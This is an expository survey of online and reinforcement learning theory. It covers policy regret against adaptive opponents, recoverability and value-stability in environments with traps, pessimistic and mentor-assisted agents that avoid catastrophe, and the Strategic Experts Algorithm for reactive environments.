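The second row was the first known case in which bandit feedback makes regret grow faster with $T$, even with only two actions. Against oblivious adversaries, bandit feedback had only worsened the dependence on the number of actions.

The $T^{2/3}$ rates also depend on the losses being related across rounds. Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir show that if the losses are independent draws from a fixed distribution, a bandit learner can again get regret close to $\sqrt T$ with only about $\log\log T$ switches. In each stage, the learner plays each remaining action for one long stretch and drops those that are clearly worse.

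### When low regret of one kind rules out the other

A learner can have low policy regret but high external regret, as when it always cooperates against tit-for-tat. In *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018) prove the stronger result that in some environments no learner can keep both low.

The construction has two actions, A and B. If the learner's last two actions were both A, then A gives a reward of ½ and B gives a reward of 1. Otherwise, both give 0.

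Always playing A earns ½ per round, or about 5,000 over 10,000 rounds, the most any constant action can earn. But the last two actions are then always A, so B would have earned 1 in each round, and the external regret is about 5,000.

A learner with low external regret can't often play A after two As, because B would have earned ½ more each time. Nearly all its reward must therefore come from playing B after two As. After each such B, it must play A twice, earning nothing, before it can earn again. So it can earn 1 at most once every three rounds, or about 3,333 in total, and its policy regret is at least about 1,667.

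Arora, Dinitz and colleagues doubt that such environments are common in practice, because an opponent usually pursues its own interests and has no reason to maximize the learner's regret. They therefore study two players who both use stable algorithms with low external regret. An algorithm is *stable* if changing the other player's last $m$ actions changes the algorithm's probabilities only slightly on average. Hedge and EXP3 are stable because a few recent losses barely change their weights.

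Under these conditions both players also have low policy regret. A stable opponent would have done nearly the same if the learner's last few actions had been different, so accounting for its reaction changes the regret little. Tit-for-tat is not stable, because a single defection reverses its next move, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

Their definition of policy regret is also slightly different. It replaces only the learner's most recent $m$ actions with the constant action. This makes no difference against an opponent with a memory of that size, but Hedge's weights depend on the entire history. The theorem therefore doesn't establish how well a learner would have done by playing some other action against Hedge from the beginning.

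When every player has low external regret, their average play approaches a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, a pattern of joint play in which no player would gain by switching to a single fixed action if the others played as before. When every player has low policy regret, their average play approaches what Arora, Dinitz and colleagues call a *policy equilibrium*, which accounts for how the others would react to such a switch.

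Every coarse correlated equilibrium is also a policy equilibrium, but the converse is false. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two tit-for-tat players who cooperate throughout are in a policy equilibrium, because a player who changed to constant defection would soon earn 1 per round instead of 3. They are not in a coarse correlated equilibrium, since defecting would earn more if the other player kept cooperating. The game's only coarse correlated equilibrium is mutual defection.

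### What to compare with

Liu and colleagues object that policy regret usually compares the learner only with constant actions, although the natural alternatives in a repeated game are strategies like tit-for-tat. They also find the assumption of bounded memory too restrictive. Suppose two tit-for-tat players have been cooperating and one of them defects once by mistake. The other retaliates in the next round, the first retaliates in the round after that, and they take turns defecting forever, even though each player remembers only one move.

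The paper's own measure, *repeated policy regret*, lets the competitor respond to the history and change its strategy over time. Two tit-for-tat players have low regret by this measure, although their external regret grows in proportion to $T$.

Liu and colleagues prove that no learner can keep this regret low unless the competitor's strategy changes only slowly and neither the competitor nor the opponents have perfect memory. Limiting each strategy's memory to the last few rounds, or even to one, is not enough, because a player can record information in its own moves and so carry it forward indefinitely. They therefore assume that the influence of older moves fades exponentially.

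This can leave opponents very little room to react. One of their algorithms, which controls a weaker form of regret based on changing the strategy in one round at a time, requires a fading rate of at most 1/8 in a two-player game. If such an opponent cooperates half the time after one history, it must cooperate between 44% and 56% of the time after any other, a requirement that exact tit-for-tat is far from meeting.

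Another of their algorithms controls the full measure. It allows larger reactions, but it requires opponents to have a bounded memory, change their strategies slowly and choose every action with at least some minimum probability. A tit-for-tat player who makes occasional random errors would meet these conditions.

*Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) proposes limiting how much the adversary can react rather than how much it can remember. The adversary may remember everything, provided that the total effect of past actions on the losses is at most of order $\sqrt T$. It may therefore respond to an action with a tiny permanent increase in the losses, but not with an increase of 1 in every later round. The condition also excludes some adversaries that bounded memory allows, including some that only add a loss when the learner switches actions.

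### Opponents who respond to a policy

In a *Markov game*, both players' actions also change a shared state, such as the position on a board. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) studies learners who play many episodes of such a game against an opponent who may adapt to their policies in the current and earlier episodes. In one of its examples, a government learns to set taxes while its citizens adjust to each new policy, for instance by moving elsewhere. If the opponent always plays its best response to the current policy, a learner with low policy regret does nearly as well as it would with the best policy it could commit to.

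An opponent with unlimited memory can again force policy regret proportional to the number of episodes $T$. In a Markov game, though, bounding the opponent's memory isn't enough. If the opponent can change how it responds from one episode to the next, the learner can need a number of episodes that grows exponentially with episode length, even when the opponent is oblivious.

Even if the opponent follows a fixed response rule, the learner may have too many policies to try. With two actions, ten states and ten steps per episode, there are $2^{100}$ deterministic policies that choose by the current state and step. Treating each one as a separate bandit action would be infeasible, and no method does fundamentally better if the opponent can respond to different policies in unrelated ways.

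Nguyen-Tang and Arora therefore add a third condition, that the opponent responds similarly to similar policies. The learner can then learn something about other policies by trying one, and the policy regret grows only as $\sqrt T$. This doesn't contradict the $T^{2/3}$ lower bounds for bounded memory, because the adversaries in those bounds vary the losses from round to round, while here the response rule stays the same and the learner can gather evidence about it.

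In 2026, *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* extended the $\sqrt T$ rate to games in which the learner sees only part of the state, and proved that no algorithm can achieve a better dependence on $T$. The learner keeps the set of models that fit its data, picks the most favorable one, and plays the best policy for that model throughout an *epoch*. Each epoch may last twice as long as the previous one, but the learner ends it early if the data contradict the model.

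Keeping to one policy, like playing in blocks, gives the opponent time to forget the previous policy. But the number of epochs grows only with the logarithm of $T$, so the opponent's memory adds only a logarithmic term to the regret. Over a million episodes, the learner needs about twenty epochs if none ends early, compared with 10,000 blocks of 100 episodes. The method also works for opponents who never entirely forget, as long as the influence of past policies fades geometrically.

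## Irreversible mistakes and the environments that forgive them

Suppose an agent must go through one of two doors and can never come back. Behind one door it will receive a reward of 1 at every step, and behind the other a reward of 0. The agent knows all of this except which door is which.

Only two environments are possible, but no policy does well in both. The agent has no evidence when it makes the choice that matters, as with the adversary that holds a permanent grudge, so it can expect to lose at least half the available reward in one of the two environments. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses a similar pair of environments to show that every algorithm has regret proportional to $T$ in at least one of them. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

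A predictor with two such hypotheses makes at most one mistake. If a sequence is either all zeros or all ones, the first symbol shows which it is, and the predictor guesses correctly from then on. The agent may also learn the truth after one step, but by then it can't undo a wrong first action.

In Kosoy's version, the fatal action is available at every step until the agent takes it. The safe action earns 1 per step for as long as the agent keeps taking it, and the fatal one puts it permanently in a state with no reward. An agent that explores by picking one of the two actions at random in 1% of its steps will take the fatal one after about 200 steps on average. Many learning algorithms with performance guarantees explore this way, and Kosoy points out that they eventually enter every trap they encounter.

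### An opponent with a secret string

An agent can also fall into a trap and be unable to tell afterwards that it has. De Farias and Megiddo give an example based on Matching Pennies. Two players each choose heads or tails, and the learner wins 1 if the choices differ and loses 1 if they match. The opponent has a secret string of, say, twenty heads and tails, and chooses its first twenty moves by tossing a fair coin. If the learner's first twenty moves match the string, the opponent plays tails forever. Otherwise it keeps tossing the coin.

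Each expert plays a particular string for twenty rounds and heads from then on. The expert with the right string wins every round after the twentieth, so its expected total over 10,000 rounds is 9,980. Every other expert's expected total is zero. Whatever master algorithm the learner uses, it plays some string with probability at most one in 1,048,576. If that string is the right one, the learner's expected total is at most about 0.01.

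The lock with a million codes could take a long time to open, but the agent could keep trying, whereas here it has only one attempt. It also can't tell that it has failed, because an opponent that tosses a coin after a wrong string looks exactly like one with no string. De Farias and Megiddo therefore restrict their main guarantee to flexible opponents, whose long-run response to an expert doesn't depend on what happened before.

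### What it means to recover

Ryabko and Hutter look for the weakest such restriction that still makes learning possible. They judge a policy by its long-run average reward, so finitely many bad steps do harm only if they lower the rewards available later.

Recoverability only requires that the player can still achieve the best long-run average reward after any finite history. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, tit-for-tat is recoverable, since a player who has defected a thousand times can still average 3 points per round by cooperating from now on. An opponent that answers a single defection by defecting forever is not recoverable, because the best average the player can achieve then falls from 3 to 1.

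An average may never converge, so Ryabko and Hutter define recoverability using its *upper limit*, the highest value it keeps coming arbitrarily close to.

*Value-stability* also restricts the cost of recovering. Imagine two people in the same environment. One has acted optimally from the start. The other has taken $k$ arbitrary actions, then finds out what the environment is and acts as well as possible. Let $R^*$ be the reward that the first person can expect over the next $n$ steps, and $R$ the reward that the second actually receives. The environment is value-stable if, for every $\varepsilon > 0$ and every history of $k$ steps,

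$$\Pr\big(R^* - R > d(k,\varepsilon) + \varepsilon n \mid \text{history}\big) \le \varphi(n,\varepsilon),$$

where $d(k,\varepsilon)$ grows more slowly than $k$, and the values of $\varphi(n,\varepsilon)$ for $n = 1, 2, 3, \dots$ have a finite sum.

The term $d(k,\varepsilon)$ is a one-time loss from the past mistakes. The term $\varepsilon n$ allows for bad luck, and $\varphi$ bounds the probability of worse luck than that. Against tit-for-tat the loss is 3 points, however large $k$ is, because a defector who switches to cooperating earns 0 in one round and then 3 in every round.

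### Exploiting one hypothesis and testing another

Ryabko and Hutter's main theorem is that any countable class of value-stable environments has a *self-optimizing policy*, a single policy whose long-run average reward is optimal in every environment of the class. The computable value-stable environments, for example, form such a class.

The proof constructs the policy, and it is easiest to follow when the environments are deterministic. The agent's current hypothesis is the first environment on the list that fits the history, and the agent acts optimally for it. Once its average reward is within a small margin of the best average possible under that hypothesis, the agent tests a rival, which is an environment on the list that also fits the history but has a higher optimal average. During the test, the agent acts as if the rival were the true environment.

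Suppose the best possible average is 0.5 under the current hypothesis and 0.9 under the rival, and the test starts at step 10,000 and may last until step 30,000. If the rewards average 0.9 throughout the test, the agent's overall average rises to 0.77, which is inconsistent with the current hypothesis. If they fall short, the agent abandons the test early and returns to its current hypothesis, with a smaller margin. It repeats the test until one of the hypotheses no longer fits the history, which must happen after finitely many rounds because the two can't both be right about the best average.

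This procedure removes every false hypothesis that would reduce the agent's reward. If a hypothesis's optimal average reward is too high, the agent earns less than that average when acting on it and discards it. If the average is too low, the agent eventually tries the true environment as a rival hypothesis and earns more than the false one allows, so it discards the false one. If the average is correct, the agent either earns it anyway or notices a shortfall and discards the hypothesis.

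After finitely many replacements, the current hypothesis is the true environment or an equivalent one. The agent can't know this, so it never stops testing, and each test of a false rival loses reward. If the rival is true, the agent's actions up to step $k$ might have done damage, so the agent has to accept a shortfall of $d(k,\varepsilon)$ before drawing any conclusion. Because $d(k,\varepsilon)$ becomes negligible relative to $k$, the share of total reward lost to tests goes to zero.

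In random environments, a history rarely contradicts a hypothesis outright. The agent therefore divides the probability the hypothesis gives the history by the probability a Bayes mixture of the whole class gives it, and sets the hypothesis aside when this ratio drops below a threshold. For the true environment, the ratio stays above some positive number with probability one. The agent doesn't know that number, so it halves the threshold each time it sets aside its current hypothesis, which allows it to reconsider an environment it wrongly rejected.

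Recoverability alone supports a weaker theorem. For any countable class of recoverable environments, there is a policy whose average reward comes arbitrarily close to the optimum infinitely often, though it may do badly in between. The agent cycles through the environments forever, following each one's optimal policy until the average reward gets close to its target or the statistical test rejects that environment.

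Neither theorem gives a rate, so an agent may need an extremely long time to get near the optimum.

### Why prediction tasks and many decision processes qualify

Passive environments are value-stable because bad forecasts do not reduce the rewards available later. In Ryabko and Hutter's version of sequence prediction, a correct forecast of the next symbol's probabilities earns 1 and any other forecast earns 0. In this setting, $d(k,\varepsilon)$ is never more than 1.

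The best-known reactive environments are *Markov decision processes* (MDPs). In an MDP the agent sees the current *state*, and the probabilities of the next state depend only on that state and the agent's action. An MDP is *ergodic* if some policy visits every state infinitely often with probability one. According to Hutter's *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, this is the least demanding definition in use, since others require every policy to do so.

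A taxi driver in a city without one-way exits is in an ergodic MDP. The drive back from the wrong district is equally short after a day there or a year. An agent that has made mistakes in a finite ergodic MDP likewise has to travel to a state that an optimal policy visits. The expected length of that trip is finite and doesn't depend on $k$, and the chance of a much longer trip falls exponentially with its length. Ryabko and Hutter can therefore set $d(k,\varepsilon)$ to zero, since the term $\varepsilon n$ covers the trip.

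For ergodic MDPs, Hutter also describes a policy whose average reward approaches the optimum at a known rate. Over $m$ steps, the agent acts at random for about $m^{2/3}$ steps, estimates the transition probabilities, and then acts optimally for its estimate. In a million steps it explores for 10,000, or 1% of the time. An estimate from 10,000 observations has an error of order 1%, so the average reward falls short of the optimum by order $m^{-1/3}$.

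The constant in front of that rate can be enormous, because random actions may take exponentially long to reach some states. The lock with a million codes is an example, and it is an ergodic MDP if it shuts again after each opening.

An MDP that isn't ergodic may contain regions that the agent can enter but not leave, or leave but not reenter. *Multichain* MDPs allow for such regions, and *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (2026) mentions a steep slope that an agent can descend but not climb. Its new learning methods require the transition graph, which records the states that can follow each state and action. The graph would not be enough for an agent with a single attempt at the two doors, because the graph doesn't include the rewards behind them.

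### A row of slot machines

Ryabko and Hutter use an endless row of slot machines, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, to show that recoverability and value-stability differ. Each machine pays 1 with its own fixed probability and 0 otherwise. The agent starts at machine 0 and at each step can play the machine in front of it, move one machine up the row, or move down. Moving earns nothing.

Suppose first that moving down returns the agent straight to machine 0. The environment is then value-stable for any payout probabilities. The best machines may be far up the row, or there may always be a better one further on, but an optimal policy can climb so slowly that it has reached at most machine $\sqrt t$ by step $t$. An agent that has spent 10,000 steps on a pointless climb needs one step to return to the start and at most about 100 more to catch up. The loss $d(k,\varepsilon)$ is of order $\sqrt k$,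 which grows more slowly than $k$.

Now suppose that moving down takes the agent down only one machine, that machine 0 always pays, and that the others never do. After climbing for 10,000 steps, the agent must walk down for another 10,000 without any reward. It can always get back, so the environment is recoverable. But the price of recovery is $k$, so the environment is not value-stable. (With other payout probabilities it may be, for example if all machines are equally good.)

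The row has infinitely many positions, so in general no finite-state MDP can represent it, even one with some states hidden from the agent. Value-stability therefore covers more than the finite models that most learning theory assumes.

### When recovery costs as much as the mistake

Another construction by Ryabko and Hutter shows what goes wrong when $d(k,\varepsilon)$ grows in proportion to $k$. The agent has two actions, A and B. In the basic environment, A always gives a reward of 1 and B always gives 0. For each positive integer $s$, there is another environment in which A also always gives 1, but B gives 2 if the agent has taken A at least $s$ times and its longest run of consecutive B's is longer than its total number of A's, and 0 otherwise.

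An agent that has taken A 10,000 times can still reach the higher reward in environment 5,000, but only by taking B 10,001 times in a row. Until it completes that run, it sees exactly what it would see in the basic environment.

To be optimal in all the numbered environments, the agent must keep making such runs, after ever larger numbers of A's. In the basic environment, each completed run brings the agent's average reward down to ½ or less, although it could have averaged 1 by always taking A. If the agent stops making these runs, it averages at most 1 in some numbered environment where 2 was possible. Therefore, no policy is self-optimizing for the whole class.

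Without the basic environment, the class does have a self-optimizing policy. The agent can alternate longer and longer blocks of A's and B's until a run of B's is rewarded, which eventually happens, and then continue with B forever. The reward lost in the failed runs is finite, so it doesn't affect the long-run average. The numbered environments are still not value-stable, so value-stability, though sufficient for learning a countable class, is not necessary.

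The theorem also requires the class to be countable. Every deterministic sequence, treated as a prediction task, is value-stable on its own, but there are uncountably many of them, and for any predictor, some sequence makes every prediction wrong. Countability isn't necessary for a policy to succeed either, since Hutter's policy works for the uncountable class of all ergodic MDPs. Ryabko and Hutter leave open which conditions are necessary and sufficient.

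### Lowering the target

When traps are unavoidable, we can ask for a weaker guarantee. Ryabko and Hutter define the *worst-case optimal value* of an environment as the highest average reward that is still attainable after any finite history, however bad. Against the opponent that never forgives a defection, this value is 1, since a player who has already defected can do no better than mutual defection. If every environment in a countable class satisfies a version of value-stability with this lower value as the reference level, there is a policy whose long-run average reward is at least the worst-case optimal value in each of them.

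This target separates permanent damage from temporary losses and requires the agent to recover from the temporary ones. But it can be very low, as in the two-door example, where it is 0 and any policy achieves it.

Another way to lower the target is to compare the agent with a better policy only in the states the agent has reached. Plaut and colleagues point out that an agent that has gone through the bad door then counts as a success, because every action is equally good from there on. External regret has the same defect.

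### Assuming the worst

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, instead design an agent that avoids doing anything for the first time. The agent has a countable list of possible environments that includes the true one, and it updates their weights as a Bayes mixture does. At each step it takes the environments with the largest weights until together they hold more than a fraction $\beta$ of the total. It then chooses the policy with the best worst case among them,

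$$\max_\pi \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}_\beta} V_\nu^\pi,$$

where $\mathcal{M}_\beta$ is the set of environments it has taken and $V_\nu^\pi$ is the expected discounted reward of policy $\pi$ in environment $\nu$. Discounting gives later rewards less weight.

An agent like this would never explore, so Cohen and Hutter add a mentor who can act for it. The agent is likely to defer to the mentor when it believes the mentor could earn much more than the agent would in its own worst case. It always defers when its worst case is zero for every policy. With the two doors, equal weights and $\beta \ge ½$, both doors have a worst case of zero, so the agent lets the mentor choose.

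The safety theorem applies to any event $E$ that has never happened, even one the designers can't describe. For each $E$, the agent's list contains a doomsday version of the true environment that is identical until $E$ happens and gives no reward afterward. As long as $E$ hasn't happened, both environments fit the data equally well, so the ratio $c$ of their weights never changes. If $\beta$ is close enough to 1, the agent always considers the doomsday version. The worst-case value of causing $E$ is then zero, so the agent either does something else or defers.

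The remaining risk is that the true environment's weight might temporarily fall so low that the doomsday version drops out. The chance that a true hypothesis's weight ever falls to $1/x$ of its initial value $w_\mu$ is at most $1/x$. The probability that the agent never causes $E$ for the first time is therefore at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c\,w_\mu}.$$

If the true environment starts with a weight of 0.01 and the doomsday version with a thousandth of that, 99% safety requires $\beta = 0.9999999$. Having the mentor take all the actions for an initial period can help by raising the true environment's weight.

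Cohen and Hutter also prove that the probability of deferring tends to zero, and that the agent's expected future reward is eventually at least as high as the mentor's policy would get from the same point. The agent can even do better than the mentor. For example, if the mentor tosses a coin to choose between an action that gives reward 1 and one that gives ½, the agent learns to favor the first.

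These performance results hold only in the limit, and computing the agent's choices is intractable except for very simple lists of environments. The safety theorem does not rule out the mentor causing $E$, and its guarantee no longer applies to the agent once that has happened. The theorem also covers every unprecedented event in a broad computational class, whether harmful or beneficial, so the agent may miss improvements that nobody has tried.

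### Asking for help

Kosoy obtains an explicit regret bound by assuming more about the advisor. In *delegative reinforcement learning*, the agent either acts or delegates the step to an advisor and observes the advisor's action. The advisor must never take an action that lowers the best attainable long-run reward, and must take an optimal one with at least some small probability. The agent has a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both an MDP and the advisor's behavior in it.

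The agent repeatedly samples a hypothesis from its current beliefs and follows that hypothesis's optimal policy for a while. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis it hasn't ruled out. If so, the action is safe; otherwise, the agent delegates to the advisor.

At the two doors, neither action passes this check, so the agent delegates to the advisor. When the advisor goes left, the agent rules out the hypothesis that left is the bad door. After this one delegation, it knows which door is good without having risked the wrong one, much as a forecaster learns from an outcome it didn't cause.

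With a discount factor $\gamma$, the agent effectively plans over a horizon of $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. Kosoy's bounds are of order $H^{3/4}$ for the regret and $H^{1/4}$ for the number of delegations, or about 32,000 and 32 for a horizon of a million steps. The worst-case bounds also contain a factor of about $N^{3/2}$ for $N$ hypotheses. With only ten hypotheses, this factor raises the regret bound to a million, which is as large as the horizon and so guarantees nothing. The result is therefore useful only for short lists of hypotheses or much longer horizons.

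Real agents rarely see the same state twice, so they need a way to apply advice to new states. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, assume *local generalization*, which means that if the mentor took an action in one state, the extra risk of taking it in another state is at most $L$ times the distance between the two, for some constant $L$. For instance, a treatment that a doctor considers safe for a 3-millimeter spot on an X-ray is probably safe for a similar spot of 3.1 millimeters.

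Their agent only tries to avoid catastrophe. Its payoff at each step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that step, and it tries to maximize the product of these payoffs, which is the probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether. A small average regret is not enough, because the total extra risk has to go to zero. An extra risk of 0.1% per step would be an excellent average in most prediction tasks, but over 10,000 steps it leaves a survival chance of about 1 in 22,000.

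Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that, in general, any algorithm that asks a mentor for help in a vanishing share of steps is nearly certain to cause catastrophe in some environment, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. The exception is when the mentor's policy belongs to a class that a predictor could learn, such as one with a finite *Littlestone dimension* $D$. For such a class, some predictor makes at most $D$ mistakes in guessing the mentor's actions, whatever states come up.

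The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends this to an agent that must also earn reward, in MDPs with traps and infinitely many states. The paper uses policy regret with the mentor as the only expert, so if the agent falls into a trap the mentor would have avoided, the reward it loses at every later step counts as regret.

One version of their algorithm runs Hedge, with possible mentor policies as the experts, to predict what the mentor would do. The agent follows the prediction only if the mentor has taken that action in some state within distance $r$ of the current one. Otherwise it asks the mentor, and it also asks at random in a small share of steps to keep training the predictor.

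Together, the two safeguards limit the regret from ending up in worse states. If the agent asks at random about $q$ times in $T$ steps, a predictor that would make at most $D$ mistakes with full information makes at most $DT/q$ on average. A mistake that passes the distance check adds at most $Lr$ to the risk, because the mentor took the same action nearby. The total extra risk is then at most $LrDT/q$. When things go wrong, the agent loses at most the reward from all $T$ steps, so this regret is at most $T$ times the extra risk, or $LrDT^2/q$.

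For states described by a single number, Plaut and colleagues set $r = T^{-1/2}$ and $q = T^{3/4}$. In a million steps the agent asks at random about 32,000 times, or in 3% of steps, and the extra risk is at most $0.03\,LD$. When $n$ numbers describe a state, both the number of questions and the regret are of order $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, up to logarithmic factors. With ten numbers, ignoring constants, the agent would ask in about half of its million steps. It would need $10^{22}$ steps to bring that share down to 10%.

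Plaut and colleagues note that an earlier result by Ortner and Ryabko has the same exponent for infinite-state MDPs in which every mistake is recoverable. Having a mentor therefore replaces the assumption that mistakes are recoverable without making the rate worse. But the agent must measure exactly how far each new state is from those it has asked about. In practice this means recognizing unfamiliar situations without error, which Plaut and colleagues describe as a major open problem.

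## Master algorithms for reactive environments

An agent without a mentor has to find out how the environment responds to each expert. A single step is too short a trial, because the response may come later. Master algorithms for reactive environments therefore put one expert in control for a stretch of steps and judge it only by the reward it earned during that stretch. They also make the stretches longer over time, since nobody knows in advance how slowly the environment responds.

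### How long a trial has to be

Suppose the experts "always cooperate" and "always defect" take turns playing against tit-for-tat. In the first round after each switch, tit-for-tat is still responding to the previous expert, so the defector earns 4 in its first round and 1 in each later round, while the cooperator earns 0 and then 3. Each expert's average reward therefore depends on how long it stays in control.

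| Rounds in a stretch | Defector, after the cooperator | Cooperator, after the defector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 1.75 | 2.25 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 1.03 | 2.97 |

A master that compares these averages ranks the wrong expert higher until the stretches are longer than three rounds. The comparison puts the cooperator at a disadvantage, because each expert starts with the response to the other's last move. If both started from the same history, stretches of two rounds would be enough to rank the cooperator higher. The cooperator would average 1.5 and the defector 1 after a defection, and 3 and 2.5 after a cooperation.

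Other opponents require longer stretches. Poland and Hutter also consider "three tit-for-tat", which cooperates only after the learner has cooperated three times in a row. Against this opponent, a cooperator that takes over from a defector earns nothing for three rounds, and it earns more than the defector only if the stretches are longer than six rounds. For any fixed length, some opponent takes too long to resume cooperating, so the stretches have to keep growing if the opponent's memory is unlimited.

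### The Strategic Experts Algorithm

De Farias and Megiddo built their *Strategic Experts Algorithm* on this idea in 2003. For each expert $e$, it stores the number of stretches the expert has had, $n_e$, and the expert's average reward per step, $M_e$, both initially zero. Stretch $i$ then goes as follows.

1. With probability $1/i$, the algorithm explores by picking any expert at random. Otherwise it picks the expert with the highest $M_e$, breaking ties at random.
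2. It raises $n_e$ by one for the expert it picked, and follows that expert for $n_e$ steps.
3. It calculates the average reward $R$ over those steps and updates the expert's record:

$$M_e \leftarrow M_e + \frac{2}{n_e+1}\,(R - M_e).$$

The factor $2/(n_e+1)$ gives every step the same weight. An expert's stretches last 1, 2, 3 steps and so on, so $n_e$ stretches total $n_e(n_e+1)/2$ steps. The latest stretch accounts for $n_e$ of them, a share of $2/(n_e+1)$. The algorithm never estimates what an expert would have earned at other times, and it doesn't need to observe the opponent's moves.

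Against tit-for-tat, a lot depends on which expert the algorithm chooses for the first stretch, which is always exploratory. Suppose it chooses the defector, which earns 4 in its single round. In its next stretch the defector earns 1 in each of two rounds, so its average drops to 2 and keeps falling toward 1. The cooperator's average is still 0, so the algorithm chooses it only when exploring. If each of the cooperator's stretches follows one of the defector's, it earns 0 in the first, 0 and 3 in the second, and 0, 3 and 3 in the third. This raises its average to 1.5, which is usually enough to overtake the defector.

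The third of those stretches may come very late. After the first stretch, the expected number of exploratory stretches up to stretch $i$ is $\frac12 + \frac13 + \dots + \frac1i$, or about $\ln i - 0.42$, and on average half of them go to the cooperator. The cooperator's expected number reaches three only at stretch 616, after the defector has been in control for about 188,000 rounds. If the cooperator gets the first stretch instead, it earns 3 immediately, and the algorithm usually settles on cooperation much sooner.

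### Two guarantees

The first theorem needs no assumptions about the opponent or the experts. Let $M(s)$ be the algorithm's average reward over the first $s$ steps, and let $M_e(i)$ be the value of $M_e$ after stretch $i$. With probability one,

$$\liminf_{s\to\infty} M(s) \ge \max_e\, \liminf_{i\to\infty} M_e(i).$$

The *liminf* is the lowest value that an average keeps returning to, and it exists even if the average never converges. So in the long run, the algorithm's average reward per step is at least as high as the best expert's was while that expert was in control.

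The proof must show that the algorithm follows inferior experts for a vanishing share of the time. If an expert's average stays below the best expert's, the algorithm eventually follows it only when exploring. The difficult case is an expert whose average repeatedly rises to the top and falls back. Its average falls noticeably only after a number of new stretches proportional to the number it has already had. Once it has fallen behind the best expert, it gets those stretches only through exploration, which is rare, so the algorithm follows better experts for far longer in the meantime.

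An expert that gets a small share of the stretches controls an even smaller share of the steps, because its stretches lengthen only when the algorithm follows it. If one of two experts has had 100 of the first 10,000 stretches, it has been in control for 5,050 of about 49 million steps.

This theorem implies that if one of the experts plays a *maximin* strategy, the one with the best worst case in a single round, the algorithm's long-run average is at least that worst case. The same holds if Hedge or another algorithm with low external regret is on the list, because such an algorithm secures the same amount.

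The theorem doesn't establish what an expert would have earned if it had been in control from the start. For that, de Farias and Megiddo assume a *flexible* opponent, whose long-run response to an expert doesn't depend on what happened before. An opponent is flexible with respect to expert $e$ if there are constants $\mu_e$, $c$ and $\tau > 1/4$ such that, after any history, the expert's rewards $R_1,\dots,R_s$ over its next $s$ steps satisfy

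$$\mathbf{E}\left|\frac{R_1+\dots+R_s}{s}-\mu_e\right| \le \frac{c}{s^{\tau}}.$$

Tit-for-tat is flexible with respect to both experts in the example. Whenever the cooperator takes over, it earns 3 per round, except perhaps in the first, so its total over $s$ rounds is within 3 of $3s$. The condition therefore holds with $\mu_e = 3$, $c = 3$ and $\tau = 1$. For the defector, $\mu_e = 1$, and $c$ and $\tau$ are the same.

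The second theorem guarantees that, with probability one, the algorithm's long-run average is at least the largest $\mu_e$ if the opponent is flexible with respect to every expert on the list. The algorithm therefore averages 3 points per round against tit-for-tat in the long run. A flexible opponent eventually stops reacting to what the other experts did, and the growing stretches give it time to do so.

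Many opponents with limited memory qualify. De Farias and Megiddo mention opponents that respond to how often the learner has made each move, giving less weight to older moves.

Flexibility depends on the expert as well as the opponent, so limiting the opponent's memory isn't enough to guarantee it. Suppose the list also contains a tit-for-tat expert, and the opponent plays tit-for-tat. If the expert takes over after mutual cooperation, both players cooperate forever and the expert averages 3. After mutual defection, it averages 1. If only one player has just defected, they take turns defecting and the expert averages 2. Earlier play has a lasting effect because the expert also copies the other player's last move. For opponents and experts with finitely many internal states, de Farias and Megiddo therefore require that the pair reach the same set of recurring situations from any starting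 point.

### How much to explore

In 2004 de Farias and Megiddo replaced flexibility with a weaker notion that also covers the tit-for-tat expert. The *$\tau$-value* of an expert is the largest $\mu$ such that, after any history, the expert's expected average over the next $s$ steps is at least $\mu - c/s^{\tau}$ for some constant $c$. The average doesn't have to converge, and it may be higher after some histories than after others. The tit-for-tat expert has a $\tau$-value of 1 against tit-for-tat, although it would have averaged 3 if followed from the start. Against the Matching Pennies opponent with a secret string, the expert with the correct string has a $\tau$-value of 0, because it can only break even after a wrong start.

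The same paper allows any probability $p_i$ of exploring in stretch $i$. The long-run average is at least the best $\tau$-value if the expected number of exploratory stretches grows without limit but their share of all stretches goes to zero. The original choice, $p_i = 1/i$, meets both conditions but makes learning very slow. To come within $\varepsilon$ of the best $\tau$-value, the method needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$ exploratory stretches, ignoring constant factors, or 100 for $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The expected number of exploratory stretches reaches 100 after about $10^{43}$ stretches with $p_i = 1/i$, compared with about 2,600 with $p_i = 1/\sqrt i$.

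De Farias and Megiddo compare several schedules by the number of stretches that is enough to guarantee a shortfall of at most $\varepsilon$ with high probability. In the table, $N$ is the number of experts, and the orders omit logarithmic factors.

| When to explore | Stretches needed | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Only at the beginning | Polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$, with $N^{1.5}$ | Misses any later change in the environment |
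| With probability $1/i$ | Exponential in $1/\varepsilon$ and $N$ | Very slow |
| With probability $1/\sqrt i$ | At most of order $N^{2.5}/\varepsilon^5$ | Notices late changes more and more slowly |
| At a small constant rate | Of order $N^2/\varepsilon^5$ | Always falls slightly short of the best expert |

Exploring only at the beginning minimizes the bound, but the master must then decide in advance when to stop exploring, and the best time to stop depends on quantities it may not be able to observe. A constant exploration rate is the natural choice when the environment may change.

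These figures are numbers of stretches, which get longer over time. For a fixed number of experts, $i$ stretches take on the order of $i^2$ steps. With $p_i = 1/\sqrt i$, reducing the shortfall to $\varepsilon$ therefore takes up to about $1/\varepsilon^{10}$ steps, so the bound on the shortfall after $T$ steps is of order $T^{-1/10}$, up to logarithmic factors.

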